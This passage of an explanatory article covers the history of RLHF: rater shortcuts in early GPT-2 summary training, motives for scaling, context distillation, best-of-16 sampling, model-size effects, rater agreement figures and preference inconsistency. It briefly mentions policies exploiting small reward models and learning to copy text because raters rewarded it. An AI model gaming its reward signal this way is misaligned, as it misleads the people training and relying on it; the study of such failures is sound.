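| Original GPT-2 | 96% | 6 of 30 | 92% | 6 of 30 |
| Trained on ratings | 29% | 26 of 30 | 3% | 29 of 30 |
| Trained on example summaries | 97% | 8 of 30 | 84% | 19 of 30 |
| Trained on both | 94% | 11 of 30 | 70% | 20 of 30 |

The paper offered two explanations. The first is that copying is the easiest way for a weak model to be accurate. Raters had instructions to penalise false statements but none to penalise copying. When the original GPT-2 happened to copy, its summary was true, so raters chose it and training reinforced copying. The models that paraphrased often swapped names or combined separate sentences into something false.

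This can't explain why raters also preferred copied sentences to the human-written summaries, which OpenAI's researchers found accurate and better at conveying the main message. The second reading is that many raters had stopped evaluating the summaries properly. They wanted to work quickly and could do so by following a rule that the researchers put as "if the summary copies, then select it."

The 96% figure probably overstates the problem a little. Reddit users wrote the human summaries in that comparison, and some were jokes. For a long post about a singer's music, the human summary was "Emma music gud yes very love magic", and a rater could reasonably prefer almost any other summary. Raters may also have marked down human summaries for mentioning facts that appeared after the 500-token cutoff. But the three copied sentences also beat the human summaries on 89% of news articles, where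 jokes are unlikely to explain the result.

The two readings are compatible. Among GPT-2's outputs, copying was a good sign of accuracy because paraphrases were usually wrong. A rater who looked only for copied sentences would have picked mostly accurate summaries and seemed reliable. This shortcut failed when a copied summary was compared with a person's accurate paraphrase, and it did not reward the policy for learning to paraphrase accurately.

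The agreement rates also suggest a shared shortcut. Two people choosing the best of four at random would agree 25% of the time, and the authors agreed with one another only about 60% of the time. Agreement that involved raters ranged from 38% to 46%. The paper's main text and appendix label those figures differently, and the table uses the appendix's labels because the appendix has the full breakdown.

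| Who is compared | Happy continuations | Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Two authors | 62% | 61% |
| An author and a rater | 44% | 38% |
| Two raters | 38% | 46% |

If each rater judged like an author some of the time and picked at random otherwise, the 44% agreement with authors on happy continuations would mean that raters judged like authors about half the time. Two such raters should agree on about 35% of questions, close to the measured 38%. The same calculation for summaries predicts 30%, but the raters agreed with each other on 46%, which was also more often than they agreed with the authors. The samples were small, with margins of up to 5 points, but this is the pattern to expect if many raters relied on the same wrong cue rather than making random errors.

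Ziegler and colleagues blamed the quality of their data more than the method. Ratings had to come back within about half an hour so that training could continue, and by the time the system identified a careless rater, some of that person's answers had already been used to train the reward model. They planned to collect ratings in large batches instead, which would leave time for checks. They also suggested asking raters to describe what was wrong with a summary or to correct it. Two people who disagree about which flaw is worst can usually still agree that both flaws are real.

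## How larger language models met the requirement

GPT-2 wrote few accurate paraphrases, so even careful raters had little to reward. Dario Amodei, who had started a safety team at OpenAI, wanted stronger models for this kind of training. He told the journalist Karen Hao in 2019 that he wanted a language model that people could give feedback on and that was strong enough to discuss human values with them.

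### Why OpenAI scaled up

Amodei later co-founded the AI company Anthropic. In a conversation among its founders that Anthropic published, he called RLHF "the whole reason for scaling these models up", because earlier models "weren't smart enough" for it. Scaling up a model means giving it more parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) and training it on more text with more computing power. The largest GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters, and GPT-3 had 175 billion.

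"The whole reason" is probably too strong. Chris Olah, another co-founder, immediately added that the safety team had also worked on scaling to forecast AI progress, which they hoped would make people take them and the problem of safety seriously. Amodei agreed. The founders also recalled hoping that language models would have to absorb people's shared, unspoken knowledge, at a time when many expected powerful AI that might not understand human values at all.

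Hao reports other motives at OpenAI that had less to do with safety. Amodei came to see larger language models as perhaps the fastest route to artificial general intelligence, and he wanted GPT-3 to be as big as possible to extend the company's lead. Ilya Sutskever wanted to test his idea that transformers would keep improving with size. Greg Brockman wanted to raise the company's profile, and Sam Altman wanted to make the biggest bet available.

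Some people in AI safety blame this work for speeding up AI development. Amodei's circle helped build GPT-2 and GPT-3, and published the scaling laws, which describe how a model's performance improves with its size, data and computing power. After GPT-3, DeepMind put more resources into large language models, and researchers at Google and Meta pressed their managers to do the same. The critics think a team that wanted more time to make AI safe should have tried to slow AI development rather than lead it.

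In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano defends his part in developing RLHF. He argues that it is hard to work on the deeper problems of alignment until someone has built the basic solution and seen where it fails, and that other people would have developed RLHF anyway. He also thinks RLHF added little to AI's commercial value at the time, because imitating good examples works nearly as well. He argues that holding it back would have let people underestimate AI for longer and made later progress more abrupt. He makes what he calls a wild guess that his work on RLHF and early language models from 2017 to 2020 sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent and brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days.

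One commenter on the post questioned this, arguing that RLHF was the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, and that ChatGPT's success did as much for AI capabilities as about $10 billion of investment. Christiano replied that the model had also improved in other ways since GPT-3. He said ChatGPT became popular because it was a conversational assistant that anyone could easily try, at a time when the public hadn't noticed how good language models had become. He expected that training on good example dialogues alone would have had a very similar effect.

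That reply defends RLHF as a method, while the critics' main complaint is about scaling. If OpenAI scaled its models to use RLHF, RLHF is partly responsible for the harms of scaling. How much depends on whether OpenAI would have built GPT-3 without that motive. The other motives that Olah and Hao describe suggest that it would have. That helps Christiano's case, but it doesn't address the complaint that safety researchers did so much of the scaling themselves.

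### Turning continuations into answers

A base model only continues text, however large it is. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) had raters chat with models of up to 52 billion parameters, all of which had a prompt. Without one, a model would have been very unlikely to keep to the form of a dialogue or to stop at the end of its turn.

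The researchers placed 14 invented conversations, about 4,600 words in all, before the user's message. The assistant in these conversations is always polite, helpful and accurate, so the model is likely to continue the text with a similar answer. Two of the researchers had written the conversations without much planning. A shorter prompt with only one conversation seemed to do worse with raters.

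The long prompt used up more than half of the 8,192 tokens that the models could read at once. To get rid of it, Askell's team trained a copy of the model to behave without the prompt as the original behaved with it, a method they called context distillation. It minimises this loss:

loss = D_KL( p₀(X|C) ‖ p_θ(X) )

Here C is the prompt, X is the text that follows, p₀ is the original model and p_θ is the copy. D_KL is the same divergence that the KL penalty uses. It is zero when the copy, with no prompt, gives every text the same probability as the original does given the prompt.

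Ordinary fine-tuning on the 14 conversations would instead have trained the model to predict more text like the prompt. In the researchers' example, a model with the numbers from 1 to 63 in its prompt predicts 64 next. Fine-tuning a model on that list doesn't make it start at 64, although it quickly learns to continue the count once a sequence has begun. Distillation worked almost as well as using the prompt. Raters preferred the prompted model to the distilled one about 53% of the time.

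On two tests of Python programming, the prompt improved the 13B and 52B models but made the smaller ones worse, apparently by confusing them. Prompting a small model to make its answers ratable could therefore also reduce its ability.

Supervised fine-tuning improves a model's outputs more than prompting does. When Ouyang and colleagues built InstructGPT, raters liked plain GPT-3's outputs least. A well-chosen prompt with a few examples improved them considerably, fine-tuning on people's example answers improved them further, and RLHF further still. Most of the comparisons for the reward model came from the fine-tuned models, so the raters were mainly choosing between attempts to do what the user had asked.

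Developers can also improve the responses raters see by generating several and showing only the best. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, asked raters to chat with a model about anything they liked and to choose the more helpful and honest of two responses at each turn. The first 44,000 comparisons of helpfulness came from a 52B model with a distilled prompt. The team trained a reward model on these ratings, then had the 52B model write several candidate responses, most often 16, from which the reward model selected the best. This supplied another 52,000 comparisons. A final 22,000 came from models already trained with RLHF.

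Picking the best of 16 responses makes rare qualities common if the reward model scores them highly. If one response in ten has such a quality, at least one of the 16 will have it 81% of the time. The text also stays close to what the original model would write. A given response can be picked only if it is among the 16, so picking the best makes it at most 16 times as likely.

### Results by model size

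Stiennon and colleagues trained models of two sizes on human feedback about summaries. Raters preferred the 1.3B model's summaries 61% of the time over those that Reddit users had written for their own posts. Summaries from a model ten times as large, trained only to imitate human summaries, were preferred 43% of the time. The 6.7B model trained on feedback did better than the 1.3B one. Raters gave full marks for overall quality to 45% of its summaries, compared with 23% of the Reddit users' summaries and 20% of those from a supervised model of the same size.

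Some of this advantage came from length, because the models had learned to write longer summaries, which can cover more of the post. Allowing for length lowers the feedback models' results by about 5 percentage points, which leaves the 6.7B model at about 65%. The team also couldn't afford to spend as much on high-quality example summaries for the supervised models as it had spent on ratings. Better examples might have closed part of the gap, so the experiment doesn't settle Christiano's claim that imitation works nearly as well.

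Raters preferred the outputs of the 1.3B InstructGPT to those of the 175B GPT-3, a model more than 100 times as large. At equal size, they preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3 had a few examples in its prompt. InstructGPT had gone through both supervised fine-tuning and RLHF, so these figures reflect the combined effect of both. On tasks where the answer should use only information that the user supplied, InstructGPT made something up in 21% of its outputs and GPT-3 in 41%. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions, the smallest InstructGPT (1.3B) did slightly worse than a GPT-3 of the same size, while the larger versions improved.

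Bai and colleagues found a similar split across a wider range of sizes, in seven models with 13 million to 52 billion parameters. When the prompt contained no worked examples, RLHF lowered the small models' average score on seven standard tests of knowledge, common sense and reading, and raised the average for the 13B and 52B models. With examples in the prompt, the two large models did about as well after RLHF as before. The researchers think this is partly because larger models adapt to new training more easily and lose less of what they learned earlier. They warn that studying only small models could lead to wrong conclusions about large ones.

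Small models learned from feedback even though their scores on standard tests fell. Raters saw improvement even in models more than fifty times smaller than the 52B one (below about 1B). Bai and colleagues found this surprising because almost all the ratings were of responses from 52B models, so the reward model was scoring text from small models that looked quite different from its training data. This mismatch might explain some of the small models' lower test scores.

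Raters could notice improvement only up to a point. In about 6,000 head-to-head comparisons of the prompted models, Askell and colleagues found that raters' preference for the larger model grew steadily with each increase in size from about 200 million parameters to 13 billion, but barely changed between 13 billion and 52 billion. The researchers didn't believe that the two largest models were equally capable, and attributed the result to the raters, who had only simple instructions and an incentive to finish quickly.

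### Was it the size of the models?

These results fit Amodei's account that models had to become capable enough before people could usefully rate their outputs. But several things changed at once between GPT-2's copied summaries and InstructGPT, and none of the main experiments isolated how model size affected whether people could usefully rate the outputs.

| Experiment | Models trained on feedback | Reward model | Source of the rated outputs |
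|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries, 2020 | 1.3B and 6.7B | Same size as the policy | Several models, plus Reddit users |
| InstructGPT, 2022 | 1.3B, 6B and 175B | 6B | Mostly supervised fine-tuned models |
| Anthropic's assistant, 2022 | Seven sizes, 13M to 52B | 52B, or same size as the policy | Almost entirely 52B models |

A clean test would have the same people rate a small model's outputs and a large model's outputs, use the same reward model for both, and compare the policies trained on each set of ratings. The Anthropic project is the closest of the three, but its small models learned from ratings of a large model's responses. Their improvement shows that a small policy can benefit from feedback, but it doesn't show whether people could have rated a small model's own outputs well enough to train it.

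The summary experiments suggest that model size doesn't fully explain the improvement. Ziegler's GPT-2, with 774 million parameters, learned to copy, while Stiennon's smaller model, less than twice as large, learned to write summaries that the researchers thought were good. But Stiennon's team also started from a model already fine-tuned on human summaries, trained and supervised its raters much more closely, and switched to collecting ratings in large batches. Any of these changes could have mattered more than the extra parameters.

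Larger reward models also helped. Stiennon and colleagues trained reward models with 160 million to 13 billion parameters on 8,000 to 64,000 comparisons. Doubling the data raised accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points, and doubling the model's size raised it by about 1.8, so doubling the size helped about as much as tripling the data. On summaries of news articles, which were not in the training data, the 1.3B reward model agreed with raters 62.4% of the time and the 6.7B model agreed 66.5% of the time. Raters agreed with one another 66.9% of the time. A larger reward model learns more from the same imperfect ratings, even if the outputs are no easier to judge.

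Bai's team found that policies trained with a small reward model eventually scored poorly according to the 52B reward model, and that larger reward models were harder to exploit. The 1.3B InstructGPT was trained with a reward model more than four times its own size. The size of the reward model may therefore matter more for a small policy than the size of the policy itself.

One experiment by Bai and colleagues changed the quality of the rated responses while keeping the model's size fixed. They trained two 52B policies on equal numbers of comparisons. The first used only ratings of the original model's responses. The second used an even mixture of ratings of the original model's responses, best-of-16 responses, and responses from RLHF models. Raters clearly preferred the second policy, but the quality of the raters may have improved during the project, which would also have favoured the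 mixture.

The better responses were harder to tell apart. The team's final reward model correctly predicted raters' choices 74% of the time on the original model's responses, 70% on the best-of-16 responses and 67% on those from RLHF models. Two very good responses tend to have similar scores, and choosing between them may take more skill. The harder comparisons were probably useful because they trained the reward model on the kind of response that an improved policy would later produce.

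### Do people agree more about larger models' outputs?

If larger models wrote outputs that were easier to rate, people should have agreed more often about which output was better. No published study seems to measure raters' agreement separately for models of different sizes. The closest is *Evaluation Under Imperfect Benchmarks and Ratings* (2025), in which three experts scored 80 simplified sentences from four models. Larger models tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.76), but the paper gives the experts' agreement only for all the models together. *Aya Model* (2024) reports five comparisons of multilingual models in which a second round of human ratings matched the first 57% to 77% of the time. Each comparison is in a different language, so these rates can't show the effect of size.

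The closest thing to a direct measurement uses AI judges. In *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models of five sizes with DPO, using the same nine combinations of settings for each size. Two AI judges scored the models' chat responses, and the researchers compared how the judges ranked the nine versions of each model, using a correlation where 1 would mean identical rankings.

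| Model size | Correlation between the judges' rankings |
|---|---|
| 0.6B | −0.27 |
| 1.7B | 0.90 |
| 4B | 0.98 |
| 8B | 0.90 |
| 14B | 0.95 |

The researchers suggest that the smallest model's responses may have been too alike to distinguish. If so, this is the failure that the argument for scaling predicts, and it disappears by 1.7B. With only nine versions to rank, a correlation of −0.27 is close enough to zero to be chance, so the judges' rankings at 0.6B were probably unrelated rather than opposed. The judges were themselves language models, and they ranked whole sets of responses, which are easier to agree on than a single pair.

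Better outputs do not always make raters agree more. In *Generating bilingual example sentences with large language models as lexicography assistants* (2024), people rated dictionary example sentences in French, Indonesian and Tetun, a language of Timor. Raters agreed most about the Tetun sentences, which had the most obvious mistakes. In French, more than 95% of the answers to each question about quality were "yes". The study's measure of agreement subtracts the agreement expected by chance, and two people who each said "yes" at random 95% of the time would agree on about 90% of sentences. When outputs are very good, there is therefore little disagreement to measure, and what remains is often about taste.

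Agreement may therefore rise as models stop writing incoherent text, then fall as most of their answers become good. This pattern fits both the raters' difficulty in telling Anthropic's 13B and 52B models apart and the reward model's falling accuracy on better responses. If the pattern is right, larger models met the requirement for ordinary questions once they wrote coherently but before most of their answers were good, and further scaling would make the same raters less useful.

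### How small a model can now be

Researchers have since found gains from preference training in models far smaller than GPT-3, although most recent studies use automatic labels or AI judges instead of human raters. Mahadik and colleagues found that a 4B model trained with DPO beat its supervised fine-tuned starting point an estimated 73% of the time with the best settings, but fell below it with the worst. When a small model gains nothing from preference training, the cause may therefore be unsuitable settings rather than outputs that people can't rate.

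The benefits shrink in the smallest models. In *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models*, Feng and Yang (2026) trained a model about the size of GPT-2 to detect paraphrases and continue Shakespeare's sonnets. DPO gave small gains over good supervised fine-tuning, and these varied by task. *MedLLM* (2026) describes a medical model with only 0.1 billion parameters. DPO greatly increased its confidence in correct answers relative to incorrect ones but hardly changed its accuracy. The training seems to have strengthened distinctions the model could already make, rather than adding new knowledge.

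A stronger model can also learn from the outputs of weaker ones. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) trained an 8B model with DPO on pairs of answers from two smaller models, always marking the answer from the larger of the two as better. No person or AI judge looked at the pairs. The table gives the 8B model's average score on 11 tests of knowledge, reasoning, coding and other skills.

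| Preference data | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B preferred to 0.5B | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B preferred to 1B | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B preferred to 1.5B | 63.4 |
| Pairs from much stronger models, chosen by GPT-4o | 63.0 |

The 8B model improved by learning to prefer the 1.5B model's answers to worse ones, even though the 1.5B model averages only 45.8 on the same tests. In a related test, training another 8B model to imitate weaker models' answers through supervised fine-tuning lowered its average from 63.9 to 56.1, while DPO on pairs that included the same answers raised it from 63.9 to 64.5.

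Geng's team illustrated the reason with a simpler experiment on a 3B model that used about six bold section headings per answer. When they trained it to prefer answers with three headings to answers with two, it wrote 81 per answer, turning almost every word into a heading. When both answers had three headings, little changed. When the answer with two was preferred, the model wrote about one. It had learned the direction of the difference between the answers and continued well past both examples.

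The team also proved a version of this for a simple classifier. Suppose a model's accuracy depends on how closely its parameters θ point in the ideal direction θ*, and measure this by the cosine α of the angle between them, which is 1 for a perfect match. For a better teacher c and a worse teacher r, with parameters scaled to length 1:

(θ_c − θ_r) · θ* = α_c − α_r

Two teachers that score 0.3 and 0.1 are both poor, but the difference between them still points towards the ideal by 0.2. Learning from that difference improves the student as long as the teachers' mistakes don't reinforce the student's own too strongly, which they usually don't in models with many parameters.

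Raters might therefore be able to improve a model by choosing between two mediocre answers, if they can see which is better. In this study an AI judge, GPT-4o, rated the 3B model's answer above the 1.5B model's in 80.5% of pairs. Larger gaps in quality generally produced larger gains, until the gap reached about half a point on GPT-4o's five-point scale and the benefit levelled off. But the 8B model got worse when it was trained to prefer a 72B model's answers to those of a 32B or 14B model, and the researchers don't yet know what a pair needs, besides a large enough gap, to be useful.

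## How consistently people rate, and what improves it

In experiments by Ziegler and colleagues, raters picked the same Reddit summary as the researchers only 38% of the time. A year later, Stiennon and colleagues also used Reddit summaries but changed how they hired, trained and checked raters.

### How OpenAI trained its summary raters

The researchers first compared many summaries themselves. They hired a few raters to do the same, talked through the disagreements, and wrote instructions for a larger group. The instructions listed six qualities, roughly in order of importance: essence (whether the summary represents the post well), clarity, accuracy, purpose, concision and style. The researchers gave raters no formula for trading one quality against another, and told them they would learn how through practice and feedback.

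New raters came from Upwork, a freelancing platform, and two labelling companies. They went through paid training on a shared set of summaries, and after some comparisons they learned which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The researchers kept those who worked fast enough and agreed with them often enough. They paid by the hour rather than per comparison, so raters had less reason to take shortcuts such as picking whichever summary copied the post.

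In the main task, raters read each summary and wrote down what they took it to mean before they saw the post. They then read the post and marked on a nine-point scale how confident they were that one summary was better. The researchers found that reading the summary first exposed ambiguities that raters might otherwise have missed. For example, one summary mentions only that the writer expects to cry and offend her mother-in-law. Someone who has read the post knows that she is anxious about shopping for a wedding dress without her own mother, and may supply that context without noticing that the summary leaves it out.

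Between 10% and 20% of each rater's questions came from a shared pool. The researchers used these to measure how often raters agreed, and showed raters cases where they had disagreed. They also did some comparisons themselves and checked each rater's choices against their own. They answered raters' questions in a shared chat room, held office hours and dismissed the weakest raters. To catch gradual shifts in standards, they included comparisons between the supervised model's summaries and human-written ones in most batches. Raters' preference between the two stayed roughly constant.

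OpenAI kept these methods for *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), where a second rater often gave detailed feedback on the first rater's work, and the first could respond.

### How often raters agreed

On pairs of summaries from the 1.3B supervised model, raters agreed with researchers 77% of the time, and researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time. The standard errors were 2 and 4 points, so the difference could easily be due to chance. On these pairs, trained raters agreed with researchers about as often as researchers agreed with one another.

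Some of the improvement over Ziegler's 38% comes from having two options instead of four. We can correct for this by assuming that two people agree for a good reason some of the time and otherwise match only by chance. On that assumption, Ziegler's raters agreed with researchers for a good reason 17% of the time, and Stiennon's did so 54% of the time. Researchers agreed with one another for a good reason 48% of the time in Ziegler's project and 46% in Stiennon's. Since the researchers were no more consistent in the later project, the raters' improvement probably came mostly from better selection and training rather than from an easier task.

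Agreement ranged from about 65% for the least proficient raters on the hardest pairs to about 85% for the most proficient raters on the easiest. This range reflects both the rater's skill and the pair's difficulty, but difficulty probably explains much of it, because the researchers' agreement with one another also ranged from 65% to 80% depending on the pair. When the researchers discussed the comparisons, they agreed about 95% of the time.

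Bai and colleagues used a much lighter procedure for Anthropic's assistant. They let raters decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant, and hoped that a large and varied dataset would make up for less checking. They guessed that people who wrote well and had interesting conversations with the model would also judge its answers well, so they chose raters by spot-checking their writing. About 20 people supplied about 80% of the data collected through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. The researchers later compared their own choices with the raters' on about 320 pairs, and the two groups agreed only about 63% of the time.

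For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues had applicants rank answers and flag sensitive text, and looked for about 75% agreement with their own rankings and flags. Applicants also wrote replies to delicate prompts, where the researchers looked for an average score of 6 out of 7, and named the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to recognise sensitive speech. The researchers used judgement to make the final choice. The raters they selected agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. A separate group from the same suppliers, who took no screening test, agreed 77.3% of the time.

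Screening therefore did not produce the higher agreement rate, but the team had designed it partly to find people who would notice harmful content, and such people would not necessarily agree more often about ordinary answers. The two groups also had similar preferences. Reward models trained on some raters' choices predicted those raters' choices 72.4% of the time and other raters' choices 69.6%.

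These figures are not strictly comparable because the projects used different tasks, and agreement can vary with the task even within one project. *HREF* (2024) tested 50 people on ten easy pairs, hired 16 who got at least nine right, and had them judge answers to 11 kinds of request. Their agreement averaged 67% but ranged from 59.5% to 74.3% depending on the kind of request.

| Project | Who is compared | What they judged | Agreement |
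|---|---|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues | A rater and a researcher | Summaries from one supervised model | 77% |
| Stiennon and colleagues | Two researchers | Summaries from one supervised model | 73% |
| Stiennon and colleagues | Two raters | Summaries in the training data | 72% |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Two screened raters | Answers to varied requests | 72.6% |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Two unscreened raters | Answers to varied requests | 77.3% |
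| Bai and colleagues | A rater and a researcher | Chat responses | 63% |
| *HREF* | Raters with one another | Answers to 11 kinds of request | 67% |

Agreement rates also depend on whose ratings are compared, because raters who share a shortcut, as Ziegler's may have, can agree with one another more than with researchers. The reward model was several points less accurate on Bai's 320 pairs than on the full test set, so those pairs may have been unusually hard.

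How a study handles ties can greatly change its agreement figures. Stiennon's team left out comparisons in which either person had no preference, and Bai's team dropped the weakest preferences. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), five people judged the same 120 pairs of answers and could call a tie. In 63% of their disagreements, one person called a tie and the other preferred one answer. When both people preferred one answer, they agreed well. People also differ in how readily they call a tie. Among the experts in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, one never called a tie and another called one for about a quarter of pairs. Experts who called more ties tended to agree less with the group.

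### Why three votes helped less than expected

If raters make independent mistakes, a majority vote should remove many of them. Suppose each of three raters is right 72% of the time. The majority is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

0.72³ + 3 × 0.72² × 0.28 ≈ 0.81

For pairs with enough ratings, Stiennon's team found that taking the most common choice of three raters raised agreement with researchers from 72% to 77%, a gain of 5 points instead of 9.

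Two independent raters who are each right 72% of the time should agree on about 60% of pairs, but Stiennon's raters agreed on 72%. Either they made some of the same mistakes, or they were right more than 72% of the time.

The second explanation is plausible because the 72% measures agreement with a researcher, whose own mistakes also count against the rater. If two researchers agree 73% of the time and their mistakes are independent, each is right about 84% of the time, so even perfect ratings would agree with a researcher only 84% of the time. A rater who agrees with such a researcher 72% of the time must be right about 82% of the time. A majority of three such raters would be right 92% of the time but would agree with a researcher only 78% of the time, close to the measured 77%. Two of these raters would agree with each other on 71% of pairs, close to the measured 72%.

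Shared mistakes could also limit the gain. If all the raters made the same mistake on 20% of pairs and were independently right on 90% of the rest, a majority vote would be right 78% of the time. But those raters would agree 86% of the time, far more often than Stiennon's raters did. Milder shared errors could still have helped limit the gain. These calculations are rough because they treat every pair as equally hard and combine figures from different parts of the data. They also miss mistakes that raters and researchers share, because those count as correct answers when researchers set the standard.

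The team usually collected only one rating per pair to cover more pairs. This was probably a good choice for training. Three pairs rated once are worth about 1.8 times as much as one pair rated three times, according to Ray Chowdhury and colleagues' formula for reversed labels and the accuracies above. The reward model also averages out random errors across pairs. Bai's largest reward model, trained on raters' choices, agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the raters did.

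Stiennon and colleagues found that choices raters made with low confidence were less useful for training the reward model than confident ones, but leaving out the low-confidence choices made the model less accurate. Removing the raters who agreed least with the others didn't help either. The team did use only the more confident ratings when choosing between reward models, where having clean test data mattered more than having a lot of it.

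### Good outputs are harder to rank

Agreement in Stiennon's project was lowest on pairs of summaries from a single policy trained on feedback, where even the researchers agreed only about 65% of the time. They agreed most, about 80% of the time, when they compared a supervised model's summary with a human-written one.

Agreement seems to have fallen as the summaries improved. The low figure and the 73% agreement among researchers were both for pairs of summaries from a single model, which tend to be alike, but the model behind the 73% had not yet trained on feedback. The margins of error are wide, though, and training on feedback may also have made the summaries more alike, which could by itself explain the low figure.

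Bai and colleagues' reward models became less accurate at comparing two responses as the minimum score for both rose. High-scoring pairs tend to have similar scores and take more skill to compare, and the researchers also pointed to a shortage of excellent responses in the training data. More examples could help with that shortage, but there is little to learn from comparing two responses that are almost equally good. The researchers therefore expected further training to bring smaller gains once a policy's scores were high.

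Long answers also take more time to judge. For *MM-RLHF* (2025), a dataset of ratings for models that handle images as well as text, skilled raters needed an average of six minutes for a question with long answers, roughly a hundred times as long as Christiano's raters spent on a pair of video clips. Even so, they sometimes struggled to distinguish detailed answers that contained only small errors.

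### Mistakes, tastes and missing preferences

Agreement can be low even when raters are careful. In one pair that split Stiennon's raters, the competing summary of the wedding post covers the writer's worries about dresses and her bridal party, but it also mentions doubts about trying on dresses that she never quite expresses. The summary about crying and her mother-in-law is accurate but misses most of the post. Four raters chose the fuller summary and three chose the accurate one. A rater could reasonably choose either, depending on whether they put essence first, as the instructions did, or cared more about accuracy.

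People also disagree with themselves. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants compared pairs of answers to questions they had once asked ChatGPT. Only one answer in each pair drew on personal details about them. Three days later, ten of them repeated 75 comparisons without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer 68% of the time, rising to 74% when they had first called it much better and falling to 59% when they had called it slightly better. Participants could also answer "about the same" the second time, so some of the changes were probably small.

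A 68% repeat rate is what we would expect from someone who picks the answer they favour 80% of the time. Two people with the same, equally strong preferences would also agree on only 68% of pairs. The task differs from Stiennon's and Bai's, but the result suggests that agreement of around 70% between people may not be far below the best individuals can manage on close choices.

Sometimes a rater has no preference at all. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, draw on decades of survey research showing that people will answer questions on which they have no opinion. They distinguish four kinds of response:

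- A non-attitude is an answer from someone who has no preference.
- A constructed preference is one that the person forms on the spot, so it depends on whatever they happen to notice.
- A measurement artefact comes from a problem with the task, such as a misunderstood question.
- A genuine preference stays fairly stable over time and across different wordings.

In PRISM, a dataset in which people score chatbot responses, researchers found 44 cases where the same person had given identical exchanges scores at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. One person scored a chatbot's reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. Another scored a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and then 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. The researchers classed 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as measurement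 artefacts and 1 as a genuine but unsettled preference.

The 25 non-attitudes make up 57% of the cases the researchers selected for inconsistency, so the figure does not apply to ratings in general. The classification also depends on the researchers' judgment of which exchanges a person could have a real preference about. Because people gave scores, some of the inconsistency may come from using the scale differently on different days. Asking people to compare outputs instead reduces this problem.

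Their evidence from a second dataset, PluriHarms, is more worrying because the errors seem to go mostly in one direction. People in this dataset scored how harmful various requests were. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded request for much the same thing. Less consistent people gave harm scores about 13 points lower on average, and removing the most inconsistent ones changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of the requests. Random noise alone should not have shifted the average like this.

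The scale itself could also explain the link between consistency and high harm scores, because someone who scores nearly every request close to 100 has little room to vary and so will look consistent. Ghafouri and colleagues also leave open whether removing inconsistent raters would produce better reward models, and Stiennon's results give reason to doubt that it would.

Repeating questions can't catch every problem, because two raters can each answer consistently and still disagree. One may take "helpful" to mean informative while the other takes it to mean emotionally supportive, in which case clearer instructions would help more than extra ratings. Other raters understand the question the same way but want different things. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) found that people often prefer different answers to open-ended questions even when the answers' average ratings are similar. In *When Large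 Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025), three experts rated the same conversations and disagreed for reasons that the researchers considered sound. The researchers concluded that expert ratings were not a ground truth for scoring AI judges, so they compared the judges' consistency with the experts' own.

A reward model cannot distinguish disagreement among raters from a weak preference they all share. If 60% of raters prefer short answers and 40% prefer long ones, it learns the same score gap as it would if everyone slightly preferred short answers. More ratings give a more precise estimate of the 60%, but the policy still learns to give everyone the short answers the majority prefers.

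### Rating work in 2026

Cox (2026) reported in *Inside 'Project Lily'*, for the news site 404 Media, that OpenAI uses hundreds of contractors to review real ChatGPT conversations. A contractor reads the user's prompt, summarises what the user seems to want, and then rates and critiques several responses. Writing down this aim first could expose misunderstandings before they affect the rating. Stiennon's raters took a similar step when they interpreted each summary before reading the post. The contractors also check that ChatGPT doesn't flatter users or present itself as human. Anthropic told 404 Media that it also uses human review to improve its models.

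Companies now hire many educated people for this work, though not always for their expertise. Reuters Institute's *Meet the journalists training the AI models that might replace them* describes a journalist who checks AI-generated videos for errors and feels the job uses none of his journalism skills. A Guardian article quoted in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)* reported that pay at GlobalLogic, whose raters work on Google's AI, started at $16 an hour for generalists and $21 for "super raters".

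Experts disagree about good outputs too. For *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026) recruited 16 people with at least a master's degree to compare long AI-written research reports. The team first removed reports with obvious faults and kept the two best for each question. Three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs. Any two of them agreed 71.4% of the time, and all three agreed on 57.8% of pairs. After allowing for chance, agreement was highest on law and science and lowest on the arts and daily life.

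The rate at which experts agree doesn't by itself show how much a model could still learn from their ratings. Lv and colleagues treat their experts' 71.4% agreement rate as a practical ceiling for such models, which is correct if the experts all agree on some pairs and choose at random on the rest. But the experts would agree just as often if every pair had a better report and each expert picked it about 83% of the time. In that case, a model that always picked the better report would match their majority vote 92% of the time.

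*People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, September 2026) reported that some contractors had been using AI to do their rating work. Cox spoke to three people working on OpenAI projects, and two of them knew of contractors who had lost their jobs over it. One had used AI and shared what appeared to be a termination letter. Mercor, which supplies some of the contractors, said it bans the practice and removes anyone it catches. An internal document tells the people who review contractors' work not to use AI or AI-detection software themselves. They look for repetitive wording, typical AI punctuation and work finished suspiciously fast. The article gives no estimate of how common the practice is.

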